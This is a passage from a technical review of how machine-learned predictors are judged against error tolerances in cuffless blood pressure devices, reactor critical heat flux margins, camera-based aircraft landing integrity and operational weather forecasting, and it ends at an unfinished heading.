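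Weber-Boisvert, Gosselin and Sandberg (2023), in *Intensive care photoplethysmogram datasets and machine-learning for blood pressure estimation*, give a possible reason. They compared 12,000 intensive care records with the 219 records in PPG-BP. Potail and colleagues report that 20 of 31 measures of pulse shape differed significantly between the two datasets. Models trained on either dataset lost nearly all their predictive power on the other. Intensive care patients are often on drugs that affect the blood vessels, so their pulses may not be representative of other people's.

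The test closest to everyday use comes from Aurora-BP, a dataset of people who wore a wrist sensor and an automatic cuff as they went about their day. *Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* (Shen and colleagues, 2025) used data from 483 of them, with cuff readings every half hour by day and every hour at night. The next table compares its MAE with errors from published benchmarks, several of which Potail and colleagues collected.

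| Study | Test | Systolic MAE | Diastolic MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | No separation of people reported | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Pan and colleagues | No separation of people reported | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Same people in training and test | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Ibtehaz and colleagues | Same people in training and test | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Slapničar and colleagues | New people, same hospital data | 9.4 | 6.9 |
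| Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff | New people, same hospital data | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| Shen and colleagues | Daily life | about 14 | about 10 |

These studies used different people and methods, so the table can't show exactly how much of the difference comes from leakage. But the lowest errors all come from tests that mixed people across the training and test data or didn't report keeping them apart. Potail and colleagues warn against reading the fall in published errors since 2017 as steady progress.

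Some of the error in daily life comes from the cuff. If the errors were Gaussian and the cuff's had an SD of 8 mmHg, the model's own systolic MAE would still be about 12 mmHg. Shen and colleagues gave each estimate a range, and the ranges contained the cuff reading about as often as intended. But with errors this large, a range that contained 90% of readings would have to extend nearly 30 mmHg above and below the estimate.

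### The FDA's draft for cuffless devices

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices*, proposes testing these devices against the two limits from the international cuff standard: a mean error within 5 mmHg with an SD below 8 mmHg, and the tighter SD limit that depends on the mean error. The FDA's page lists the draft as not for implementation, and even a final version would not be binding.

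The limits are old, but the draft asks a device to meet them in up to three separate tests:

- The static test checks accuracy soon after the user sets up the device.
- The stability test checks that accuracy lasts as long as the label promises. A device that needs a new cuff reading every 28 days would be tested on day 1, around day 14 and on day 28.
- The change test checks that the device follows a real rise or fall in pressure. At least 30% of readings should be large increases from the starting value and at least 30% large decreases, where large means 15 mmHg for systolic pressure and 10 for diastolic.

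The results of each test have to be judged separately, so a good static test can't make up for a poor change test. The device also has to pass in each group of intended users. The FDA recommends testing at least 85 people aged 21 to 50, and typically another 85 for each special group, such as people over 50, pregnant women or people with irregular heartbeats. It also recommends that each of three skin-tone bands make up at least a quarter of participants, because the sensors use light.

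The change test matters because a device could otherwise pass by doing almost nothing. In the Pixel Watch study, each person's systolic pressure typically varied with an SD of about 5.5 mmHg while they sat, stood and walked. A device that took a good cuff reading at the start and simply repeated it could stay below the SD limit of 8. In the FDA's change test, 60% of its systolic errors would be 15 mmHg or more, so its RMSE would be at least

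$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 15^2} \approx 11.6 \text{ mmHg}$$

If the mean error were within the limit of 5, the SD would then be at least 10.5, and the device would fail. The diastolic test is weaker. With changes of exactly 10 mmHg, a device that only repeated the starting value could have an SD of 7.7, which is just within the first limit, so it could fail only on the second.

The draft rejects the acceptance criteria of IEEE 1708, an engineering association's standard for cuffless devices. IEEE 1708 grades a device by its MAE, from A for 5 mmHg or less to D for more than 7 mmHg. The FDA says the standard gives no statistical justification for these criteria. The objection is reasonable, but the draft adds no gross-error limit, no confidence bound and no separate limits for high and low pressures. It says only that studies of devices using machine learning may need more participants, without saying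 how many.

### Whether cuff standards suit cuffless devices

*Recommendations for evaluating photoplethysmography-based algorithms for blood pressure assessment* notes that several studies have applied the cuff standard to learned models, although the standard was designed for cuffs. Mukkamala and colleagues argued in 2021 that the standard is inappropriate for cuffless devices and that many accuracy studies use methods that can mislead.

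They point out that a cuff makes a fresh measurement every time it inflates, so a test of people sitting quietly on one day is good evidence of how accurate its readings will be next month. Most cuffless devices depend on an earlier cuff reading, and the relation between pulse and pressure drifts as the user changes medicine, ages or moves the strap. The relation also changes with posture. Potail and colleagues describe a commercial bracelet that met the international criteria when people sat with the wrist at heart level. The standard deviation of its errors rose to about 10 mmHg when they lay down and about 12.5 mmHg when they stood.

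The argument against a separate standard is that a doctor reads 150 mmHg the same way whichever device produced it, so the tolerance should be the same. This seems right, since the tolerance comes from what people do with the reading. It is also compatible with the criticism, because the tests should still cover the ways each device can fail. The FDA's draft broadly takes this approach. It keeps the cuff limits and adds tests of drift and change, but leaves posture, exercise and sleep to discussions with each manufacturer. The European Society of Hypertension's recommendations for cuffless devices go further by including different positions and readings after exercise.

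A single tolerance may still be wrong for devices that do different jobs. Potail and colleagues distinguish between wellness trackers, which only have to show the right direction of change, home monitors, which prompt people to check with a cuff, and systems that doctors use to adjust medicine. A home monitor could have fairly large errors if it caught most high pressures without too many false alarms, because the cuff reading would show whether the pressure was really high. Readings used to adjust medicine have to be accurate in mmHg, especially at high pressures.

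Better standards will make little difference if manufacturers don't use them. A 2022 search that Potail and colleagues cite found 205 commercial cuffless devices. Only 11 had undergone any validity test, and none had been tested under IEEE 1708.

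## Engineering: safety limits, undetected errors and learned components

Companies have sold cuffless blood pressure monitors without any validity test, but nobody may start up a power reactor or guide aircraft down through cloud without evidence about prediction errors. Engineers in both fields separate a predictor's usual accuracy from the chance that it leads to an accident. Reactor designers use a formula's errors to set a safety margin that the plant must keep. Satellite receivers on aircraft calculate how large their position error could be and raise a warning if that figure is too large. Developers now want to use neural networks to predict when reactor fuel will overheat and to find the runway with a camera.

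### The margin before a fuel rod overheats

In a pressurised-water reactor, water flows past hot fuel rods. Small bubbles form on each rod and carry heat away efficiently, a process called nucleate boiling. If too much heat leaves each square metre of the rod, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates it. This is the departure from nucleate boiling, and the heat flow per square metre at which it happens is the critical heat flux. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*, explain that the rod's surface then gets much hotter, oxidises faster and may fail.

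Operators can't wait for a rod to reach this point, so they predict it with a correlation, a formula or table that researchers have fitted to laboratory tests. They then check the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR):

$$\text{DNBR} = \frac{\text{predicted critical heat flux}}{\text{actual heat flux}}$$

If the correlation were perfect, any ratio above 1 would be safe. Real correlations sometimes predict too high a value, so the ratio has to stay above a higher limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for a 95% probability, shown with 95% confidence, that the hottest rod avoids departure from nucleate boiling during normal operation and the disturbances expected over a plant's life.

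To find the limit, engineers divide the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one for each laboratory test. They then look for a value that, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of such ratios exceed. If the ratios are Gaussian with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the limit is

$$\text{DNBR}_{\text{limit}} = \frac{1}{m - k\,s}$$

The factor *k* decreases as the number of tests increases. It is 1.93 for 100 tests and 1.73 for 1,000, and never falls below 1.645. With 1,000 tests, a correlation that is right on average and has an SD of 8% has a limit of 1/(1 − 1.73 × 0.08) = 1.16. The hottest rod may then carry at most 86% of the predicted critical heat flux.

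If the ratios aren't Gaussian, engineers can sort them and use a low one. With 59 tests they have to use the lowest, according to the calculation Wilks introduced, and with 1,000 they can use the 39th lowest.

### A smaller average error and a larger margin

The limit depends on the low end of the distribution, so a model with better average accuracy can have a worse limit. Suppose an older correlation has Gaussian errors with an SD of 8%. A learned model's errors have an SD of 3% in 92% of cases, but in the other 8% the true critical heat flux is 30% below its prediction. The table assumes 1,000 tests of each.

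| | Older correlation | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| 39th lowest measured/predicted ratio | about 0.86 | 0.70 |
| DNBR limit | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Highest permitted heat flux, as a share of the prediction | 86% | 70% |

The learned model has the lower mean error, but a plant that adopted it would have to cut the heat from its hottest rod by nearly a fifth. An engineer who applied the Gaussian formula to the learned model would get a limit of 1.21, and a rod at that limit would overheat in 8% of cases.

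Like any 95/95 limit, the DNBR limit doesn't depend on how large the worst errors are. If the learned model failed in 3% of cases instead of 8%, about 30 of the 1,000 tests would be failures, and the 39th lowest ratio would come from a good prediction. The limit would fall to about 1.08, but in the 3% of cases where the model failed, a rod at that limit would carry a third more heat than it could safely shed.

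Reactor engineers can tolerate this partly because an overheated rod does not by itself amount to an accident. The hottest rod rarely runs at its limit, and the reactor vessel and containment building separate failed fuel from the public. But rare large errors can still do harm, and a correlation that fails in one kind of flow could affect many rods at once.

### Forty-eight learned correlations

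The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has organised the largest comparison of learned models for this task, which it specified in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (2024). Entrants could train on 24,579 measurements the NRC had released, from 59 sources covering 60 years. All the measurements came from single vertical tubes with even heating. Le Corre and colleagues, who run the comparison, then tested the models on 560 measurements that the entrants hadn't seen.

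Thirty-one institutions submitted 48 models, mostly neural networks. The baseline was a 2006 lookup table that gives the critical heat flux for combinations of pressure, flow, tube diameter and steam content. On the public data, the best models' average errors were three to five times lower than the table's. On unseen measurements within the range of the training data, they were still two to three times lower.

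About 250 of the unseen measurements lay outside that range. In tubes wider than 16 mm, the best models cut the table's errors by at most half, and most models did far worse than they had within the range. The table doesn't cover the fastest flows, so no comparison was possible there. Outside the range, models built from decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, generally did better than neural networks. That may be because a tree's prediction levels off at the edge of its data, while a network's can keep rising or falling.

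Le Corre and colleagues also varied one input at a time and plotted every model's predictions. Few models showed obvious overfitting, but the models' predictions differed widely where measurements were missing, even inside the overall range of the data. A large spread between the predictions of good models is a useful warning, since at most one of them can be right.

The results are mostly averages, such as the mean and root-mean-square percentage error. They don't include a 95/95 limit for each model, so a reactor designer can't tell which model would need the smallest margin. The OECD NEA has scheduled the full report on this phase for the end of 2026.

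### From tubes to fuel bundles

Reactor fuel comes in bundles of rods, where water mixes sideways and metal grids disturb the flow. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether six learned models trained on data from tubes also work in bundles. The models now come with CTF, a program that calculates how water flows and boils between fuel rods. The bundle data came from 4,863 older tests of square bundles with 9 to 25 rods.

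Some of the models are plain neural networks. Others are hybrids, in which a network learns to correct an existing correlation. "Local" models receive only the conditions at the point in question, while the others also receive the heated length of the tube or rod. The table gives each model's mean absolute error and the share of its predictions that are off by more than 25%. It omits two hybrids based on a poor correlation.

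| | Tubes: mean error | Tubes: beyond 25% | Bundles: mean error | Bundles: beyond 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 20.0% | 22.0% | 28.6% | 45.7% |
| Network, local | 13.8% | 13.3% | 25.9% | 38.7% |
| Corrected table, local | 12.7% | 11.9% | 22.6% | 29.1% |
| Network with length | 8.8% | 6.3% | 21.8% | 32.0% |
| Corrected table with length | 8.3% | 5.9% | 27.3% | 43.2% |

A developer who chose by the tube results would install the corrected table with length, which was best on both measures in tubes. In bundles, it was barely better than the original table. Leakage may also have inflated the tube results, because the researchers split series of similar experiments at random.

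For bundles, the network with length has the lowest mean error, but the local corrected table has the fewest errors beyond 25%. The local corrected table also has the higher SD (30.7% against 25.1%), which suggests that its worst errors are larger, so it isn't clear which of the two would need the smaller safety margin. The local corrected table was clearly better with 16 rods, and the network with length was clearly better with 25. The bundle results come from a single training run of each model, so some of these differences could be luck.

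Furlong and colleagues report errors of either sign together, though only predictions that are too high are dangerous. Every method tended to predict too low, which reduces the danger. But guarding against a prediction more than 25% too high requires a DNBR limit above 1.25. If fewer than about five-sixths of the local corrected table's errors above 25% are on the low side, more than 5% of its predictions are over 25% too high, and its limit would have to be above 1.25.

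The models were often applied to cases that their training data did not cover. Checking each input's range separately would have missed many of these, because 67% of bundle cases were within the tube data's range on every input. Only 49% had a combination of local inputs that the tube data surrounded, and only 36% did once heated length was included. The diameter input also changed meaning, from the width of the pipe for a tube to a number that stands in for the shape of the gap between rods for a bundle. A third of the bundle cases had a larger diameter than any tube.

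Error can also come from outside the correlation. In one example, changing only the assumed amount of sideways mixing altered the DNBR at the critical point by more than 45%. Furlong and colleagues avoided the mixing value recommended in an earlier study because it made that study's own correlation fit best and could have favoured one method over the others. They also had to leave out 72 tests for which CTF found no solution. Most of these had slow flow, where CTF failed about a quarter of the time, so the results are least reliable there.

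The learned models still did better than most of the general-purpose methods, including W-3, a correlation designed for bundles, which was off by more than 25% in 49% of cases. But the study doesn't compare them with the correlations that fuel makers fit to tests of their own bundles, which is the comparison that matters for a licence.

In principle, a regulator can apply the 95/95 rule to a learned correlation just as it would to an older one. The NRC has released the training data and entered its own neural network in the benchmark, but these steps fall far short of approving a learned correlation for a reactor. Le Corre and colleagues list an assessment for reactor safety analysis among their plans for fuel bundles, but with a question mark beside it.

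### Accuracy and integrity in a satellite approach

Aviation engineers define a navigation system's accuracy as the error it stays within 95% of the time. A 5% chance of a larger error would be far too high for an aircraft descending through cloud, because a badly wrong position near the ground may leave no time to prevent a crash. Engineers therefore set a separate integrity requirement, which concerns the chance that the error exceeds an alert limit and the crew gets no warning.

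In the United States, the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) broadcasts corrections to GPS and information about how far to trust it. The table gives figures for LPV, a type of approach that guides aircraft sideways and vertically. The accuracy and warning time come from Inside GNSS's *FAA Publishes WAAS Performance Standard, LPV Approach Procedures*, and the alert limits come from the FAA's *WAAS PAN Report 90*. The integrity figure comes from GPS World and is for precision approaches in general.

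| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% of errors) | 16 m | 20 m |
| Alert limit | 40 m | 50 m |
| Allowed chance of an unwarned error beyond the limit | 1 in 10 million per approach | 1 in 10 million per approach |
| Time allowed for a warning | 6.2 seconds | 6.2 seconds |

A stricter version, LPV-200, guides aircraft to 200 feet above the ground and has a vertical alert limit of 35 m.

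A system can meet the accuracy requirement and still fail the integrity requirement. If vertical errors were Gaussian and only just met the 20 m accuracy requirement, their standard deviation would be 10.2 m. About one error in a million would exceed 50 m, which is ten times the allowed rate. Satellite errors also aren't perfectly Gaussian, because a satellite's clock can jump or someone can transmit a false signal.

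### How a receiver computes its protection level

The receiver can't know its true error during a flight, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. It starts by estimating the SD of its position error, σ, from the positions of the satellites and the quality of their signals. Only one Gaussian error in ten million is larger than 5.33 SDs, so without any faults the protection level is

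$$\text{PL} = 5.33\,\sigma$$

With a σ of 5 m, the vertical protection level is 27 m, which is below the 50 m alert limit, so the crew can use the approach. With a σ of 10 m, it is 53 m and the system is marked unavailable, so the crew may have to divert even though the real error is probably less than 10 m. A receiver that always gave a protection level of one kilometre would never mislead anyone, but it would be useless because the crew could never use the approach.

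A protection level applies to a single moment, as do the weather-dependent error bars suggested for water-level forecasts. The share of errors outside tolerance is calculated over a whole test.

To cover faults, receivers can use a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Four satellites are enough to work out a position and the time, so a fifth provides a check. If the signals disagree by more than a threshold, the receiver rejects them. A small fault can still slip through, so the protection level needs a second term:

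$$\text{PL} = g\,\lambda + k\,\sigma$$

Here λ is the largest disagreement that the check might plausibly miss, and *g* is the position error per unit of disagreement under the worst kind of fault. The factor *k* serves the same purpose as 5.33, but its value depends on how the engineers divide the allowed risk between faults and ordinary noise.

### Landing by camera

A camera could guide an aircraft when GPS is jammed. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that finds the four corners of a runway in an image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. Software then works out the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and measures how far these positions are from the network's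 predictions. RAIM checks the consistency of satellite measurements in the same way.

Their main test imitated a mistake the network had made, placing the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No possible aircraft position fits such a set of corners well, and the check clearly separated the faulty cases from the normal ones. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one large fault of a known kind. The images were also already cropped around the runway, so the test didn't cover cases where a system processes the wrong part of the picture.

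Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculated the missing protection levels for a simulated runway 3 km long and 50 m wide, assuming an error of about one pixel in each coordinate. From 2 km away, the protection level along the approach was more than 700 m, while the sideways and vertical levels were between 24 and 52 m. They don't set an alert limit, but 700 m is far above any limit in the satellite requirements, and an aircraft 25 m to one side of the centreline would be over the edge of this runway.

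Four corners provide eight coordinates, and estimating position and orientation uses six of them, which leaves only two for checking. Bruvik and colleagues found two remedies. If other instruments supply the aircraft's orientation, the protection levels at 2 km fall to under 140 m along the approach, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. However, the calculation treats the supplied orientation as exact, so errors in those instruments would need a separate bound. The other remedy is to find more points. At 1 km, the protection level along the approach fell from over 400 m with four points to under 26 m with 30.

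These figures are for an allowed risk of one in 100,000, a hundred times the satellite figure, and they are based on no real images. That is typical of the field. *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports that earlier studies mostly used private data or a single simulator and rarely described their conditions of use in detail.

### Thirty million clean approaches

Test flights alone can't show that a landing system meets a limit of one in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million independent approaches without a failure. At 150 seconds each, they would last 143 years. GPS World similarly notes that a few hundred or thousand independent samples are enough to estimate a 95% error, but not the rate of an event that happens once in 47.5 years of continuous approaches.

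Engineers avoid the problem by splitting the claim into parts they can test. Bruvik and colleagues assume that the network badly misplaces any given corner in one image out of 10,000, so about one image in 2,500 contains a fault. They accept a total risk of five in a million from faults, which means the check may miss about one fault in 80. A developer could realistically support the assumed fault rate by testing around 30,000 independent corner predictions and finding no failures.

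The assumed fault rate is the first weak point. Satellite operators can estimate how often satellites fail from years of records, but nobody has comparable records for these networks, as Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge. The rate matters a lot because with only four corners the check can't handle two faults at once. Four corners make six possible pairs, so at one fault in 10,000, the chance that some pair fails together is about six in 100 million. That is negligible here, though it would be 60% of the satellite allowance. If the true rate were one in 100, the chance would be about six in 10,000, or 60 times the risk allowed here.

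That arithmetic also assumes the corners fail independently. This seems hard to defend for a camera, since fog, low sun or a taxiway that looks like a runway could spoil all four corners in the same image. Valentin and colleagues point out that if all the errors are perfectly correlated, the corners can still fit together and the check can't detect anything. Showing directly that pairs of corners fail together no more than six times in 100 million would take about 50 million clean images, so most of the saving from splitting up the claim comes from assuming independence rather than testing it.

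The Gaussian error model is just as important. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing its stated SDs by about 20%. That would be a minor fault for average accuracy, but it greatly changes the risk of a large error. If the true SD is 20% larger than stated, a bound of 5.33 SDs is actually 4.44 SDs, and the chance of exceeding it rises from one in ten million to about one in 110,000. The researchers checked the model against 1,261 images, which is enough to test the middle of the distribution but too few to test it five SDs out.

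An error bound can be derived without assuming Gaussian errors. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, used camera geometry to design networks with certifiable limits on their errors. Such a proof covers every image that fits the mathematical model, including those that no test contains. But someone still has to show that real images fit the model, and images taken with rain on the lens may not.

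A different instrument is probably the most convincing kind of redundancy. GPS and a camera are much less likely to fail together than two corners in one picture, because jamming doesn't affect a camera and fog doesn't affect GPS. They may still share a source of error, such as an incorrect survey of the runway. The monitor that compares them also has to be strict enough to catch dangerous disagreements without rejecting the camera so often that crews can't use it.

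### What the aviation standards ask for

Aviation's software standards call for engineers to trace each piece of a program back to a requirement, which nobody can do for the numbers inside a neural network. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, have been working on a joint standard for machine learning since 2019. Their slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The thresholds come from the requirements for the whole system, so the standard wouldn't set a single tolerance for every learned component.

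The first version deliberately covers only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and don't change afterwards. It also excludes software above assurance level C. Aviation assigns these levels by the harm a failure could cause, with A for failures that could destroy the aircraft and C for ones that substantially reduce its safety margins. A network that landed an airliner on its own in fog would almost certainly be above C, but one that advised the pilot or worked under an independent monitor might qualify. This limit seems sensible while the evidence for rare errors depends so heavily on assumptions.

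The first ballot on the standard produced about 1,800 comments, and the standard missed its publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the first proposal, published in November 2025, sets general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA extended its guidance on machine learning to more highly automated systems, including some that work without a person present.

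EASA expects its proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety. If it applies that standard to landing, a camera system that replaced satellite guidance would have to meet a limit of about one in ten million. Its developers would then have to justify their assumptions about independence and rare errors as well as their test results.

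## Weather and floods: how forecast centres accept learned models

Weather centres put a new model into service if it forecasts better than the current one, whereas aviation regulators start from the risk they are willing to allow. The centres use the current forecast as the baseline because they have to publish one every day, however accurate it is. The main European and American centres have put several learned models into service on that basis since early 2025.

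### From test runs to a release date

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces global forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Its traditional model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air will move. Its learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict the state six hours later, then repeats the step starting from that prediction. According to Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, the first operational version learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, and then from ECMWF's own records from 2016 to 2022.

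A forecast centre first tests a candidate model with hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates, using dates outside the model's training data. It then runs the model in real time beside the current one for months. ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, produced public forecasts four times a day from October 2023 before going into operation on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. This version, AIFS Single, gives one forecast at a time. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF added an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, which gives 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025).

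Forecasters assessed AIFS partly after the decision. When it was released, Pinnington and colleagues wrote that ECMWF could now begin to use forecasters' feedback to understand how AIFS handled individual events. In their own example, AIFS accurately forecast the US Gulf Coast snow of 21 January 2025 four days ahead, although such an event happens there only about once in 100 years.

The upgrade to version 2 followed a more formal timetable. ECMWF declared the accompanying new version of the IFS ready in September 2025. On 19 February 2026 it began a release candidate phase, in which users could try the new forecasts while the old ones were still running, and both upgrades went live on 12 May. The parallel running lasted nearly three months, but in *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* (2026) ECMWF advised users to review only the last four weeks of test data, from 14 April onwards, because earlier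 data might not be representative.

### Reading a scorecard

Centres compare an old and a new model in a scorecard, a grid of coloured boxes showing where the new model is better or worse. ECMWF's *Scorecard* for AIFS Single v2 uses two forecasts a day from January to March 2026. It covers 11 regions, ten lead times from one to ten days, and three types of score, including RMSE. A frame around a box means the difference is significant with 95% confidence.

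A single variable can have as many as 330 boxes. If the two models were equally good, about 16 of the boxes would still get a frame by chance, so a reader has to look for patterns rather than single boxes. The test period is also only three months long and includes no northern summer or Atlantic hurricane season. The NOS standard for coastal forecasts sets a year as the ideal.

*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2's scorecard was mostly favourable for the first five days, but that overall RMSE got slightly worse. Errors in Arctic air temperature two metres above the ground rose by as much as 30%. ECMWF still released version 2, and Chantry and colleagues considered its forecasts more useful because they were less smooth, even if they scored lower.

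The Arctic result depends heavily on what version 2 is compared with. Every forecast starts from an analysis, the centre's best estimate of the current weather, and the scorecard also uses the centre's analysis as its reference value. The new IFS represents snow on sea ice differently, which changed the analysis just as ECMWF was upgrading AIFS. The 30% figure comes from comparing version 2 on the new analysis with version 1.1 on the old one. When Chantry and colleagues ran both versions on the new analysis, version 2 performed better than version 1.1.

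The second comparison seems the right one for the decision, since the old analysis was about to disappear. Clare, Hahner and colleagues found in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the new analysis increased version 1's temperature errors by up to 20%, so leaving AIFS unchanged would have been worse. But users in the Arctic may still have got a poorer forecast in June than in April. The loss was smaller when forecasts were compared with observations instead of the analysis, so part of the 30% may come from the change of reference.

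The likely cause is a gap in the training data. ECMWF had only about five months of data from the new system, and December was the only northern winter month among them.

### Rain from a clear sky

The first version of AIFS had a fault that average scores were poorly suited to detecting. It forecast rain day after day under clear skies at certain fixed points, including one in the Fens in eastern England and another in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* traces the fault to training that gave too much weight to soil moisture, which led the network to learn an unphysical link between wet soil and rain.

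ECMWF retrained the model with the weight on soil moisture cut to a hundredth of its earlier value, and put the corrected version into service on 31 July, five months after the original release (ECMWF, 2025). The corrected model had equivalent skill and bias to the faulty one. The difference would have been obvious locally, but a few bad points barely change scores averaged over continents and oceans. Checking each location separately, as the NOS standard does with tide gauges, would have been a better way to catch the fault.

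### NOAA's learned global models

NOAA adapted its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) from GraphCast, a network built by Google DeepMind. *GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Sadeghi Tabas, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of training GraphCast on NOAA's own data. NOAA's *Change Log* lists demonstrations in May 2025 and the first operational version in December.

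AIGFS runs beside NOAA's physics-based model, the GFS. A 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3% of the computing that the GFS needs, according to ECO Magazine's *NOAA Deploys New Generation of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*. AIGFS predicted tropical cyclone tracks better than the GFS at longer lead times, but it predicted intensity worse. NOAA knew about the weakness in intensity forecasts when it released the model, since *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) had described it two months earlier.

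Releasing it was defensible because forecasters kept the GFS and could take the track from one model and the intensity from the other, but they need to know about the weakness to do this. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-60* (2026) announced public pages of verification results for the learned models on 17 June, six months after the release and just over two weeks into the hurricane season.

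NOAA also released a learned ensemble of 31 forecasts. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that its forecasts stay useful for a day longer than those of the physics-based ensemble. A hybrid that pools the two does better than either, which is a good reason not to treat acceptance as a choice between the old model and the new one.

The table lists the main known weaknesses and what has happened to them since.

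| Model | Weakness at release | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single, February 2025 | Maps too smooth, strongest winds too weak | Smoothing reduced in v2, but both remain known issues |
| AIFS Single, February 2025 | False rain at fixed points | Fixed in July 2025 |
| AIFS ENS, July 2025 | Traces of rain in deserts | Reduced in v2 |
| AIFS v2, May 2026 | Arctic temperatures near the ground | More training data planned for v3 |
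| AIGFS, December 2025 | Cyclone intensity worse than the GFS | Improved in July 2026 |

Not every learned model has reached this stage. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) still described forecasts up to six weeks ahead as experimental.

### Improvement without a tolerance

None of these release documents sets a maximum acceptable error for temperature, wind or rain. The centres required a new model to improve on the one they already had, but not on every measure. The NOS standard requires a coastal model both to meet its tolerances and to beat the tide table.

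The centres have decent reasons for their approach. A global forecast has millions of users, from fruit growers to shipping lines, and no single error tolerance would suit them all. A centre will also publish a forecast every day whether or not it accepts the learned model, so a slightly better forecast is worth having even if it is still poor. Where the learned model does badly, users can keep using the physics-based one.

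But, as with the tide table, a forecast can beat the current one and still not be fit for use. Suppose a fruit grower needs the forecast of the night's temperature to be within 2 °C on at least nine nights in ten. If errors are Gaussian with an RMSE of 2.0 °C, they exceed 2 °C on 32% of nights. A new model that cuts the RMSE by 10%, an excellent result on a scorecard, lowers this to 27%, which is still too high for the grower to use the forecast.

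Aviation has a different convention for airport forecasts. Annex 3 of the International Civil Aviation Organization states the operationally desirable accuracy as a range of error and a minimum percentage of cases that should fall within it. The NOS standard also pairs a tolerance with a share, but the Annex 3 figures are only "desirable", so they are a target and not a condition for putting a model into service. A weather centre could publish such figures for a few common uses without having to reject any model that missed them, and the fruit grower would learn more from them than from a percentage improvement.

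### How squared error rewards a blurred storm

Training adjusts a network to reduce a measure of error called the loss. AIFS Single and the first AIGFS used squared error, averaged over the points of a map. This loss penalizes a forecast twice for putting a storm slightly in the wrong place, once where the storm was and once where the forecast put it. Forecasters call this the double penalty.

In this example, a small storm will add 20 m/s to the wind in one of four neighbouring map squares, each equally likely. The table gives the squared errors, summed over the four squares.

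| Forecast | Right square | Wrong square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s in one square | 0 | 800 | 600 |
| No storm | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 5 m/s in all four squares | 300 | 300 | 300 |

(For the last two forecasts, the score is the same wherever the storm goes.) A forecast with a realistic storm gets the worst average score, and one with no storm does better. The best score goes to a forecast of weak wind spread over the whole area, which would never prompt a warning. The 42 cm forecast for the cold front had the best RMSE for the same reason.

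The blurred forecast's average squared error is half that of the realistic one, for any number of equally likely squares. Its RMSE is therefore 29% lower, without any better knowledge of the weather. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* puts AIFS's errors at 5% to 15% below the IFS's for most variables, and smoothing alone could in principle produce a gain of that size. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since version 2 of AIFS Single is less smooth and its RMSE is only slightly worse, but RMSE alone can't show how much of the gain comes from smoothing.

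ECMWF's list of known issues for AIFS Single shows the effects of smoothing. The model's forecasts have too little variation at scales below 1,000 km, and their weather fronts get shorter as the forecast goes on, because the sharp temperature contrasts that define them fade. The model also underestimates the strongest winds around cyclones, partly because its grid points are 28 km apart and can't capture the peak of anything much smaller.

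The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) describes how NOAA changed the training of AIGFS for version 1.1. NOAA replaced squared error at each point with a loss based on spherical harmonics, which describe a global map as a sum of waves of different lengths. Such a loss can reward a forecast for having the right amount of fine detail even if a storm is a little out of place. NOAA also trained the model on its own forecasts out to 72 hours, so that it learned to handle its earlier errors. The notice lists better cyclone intensity, better rainfall and less blurring among the results, but gives no figures. It is dated 27 July 2026, the day the new version went live.

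### Record heat, cold and wind

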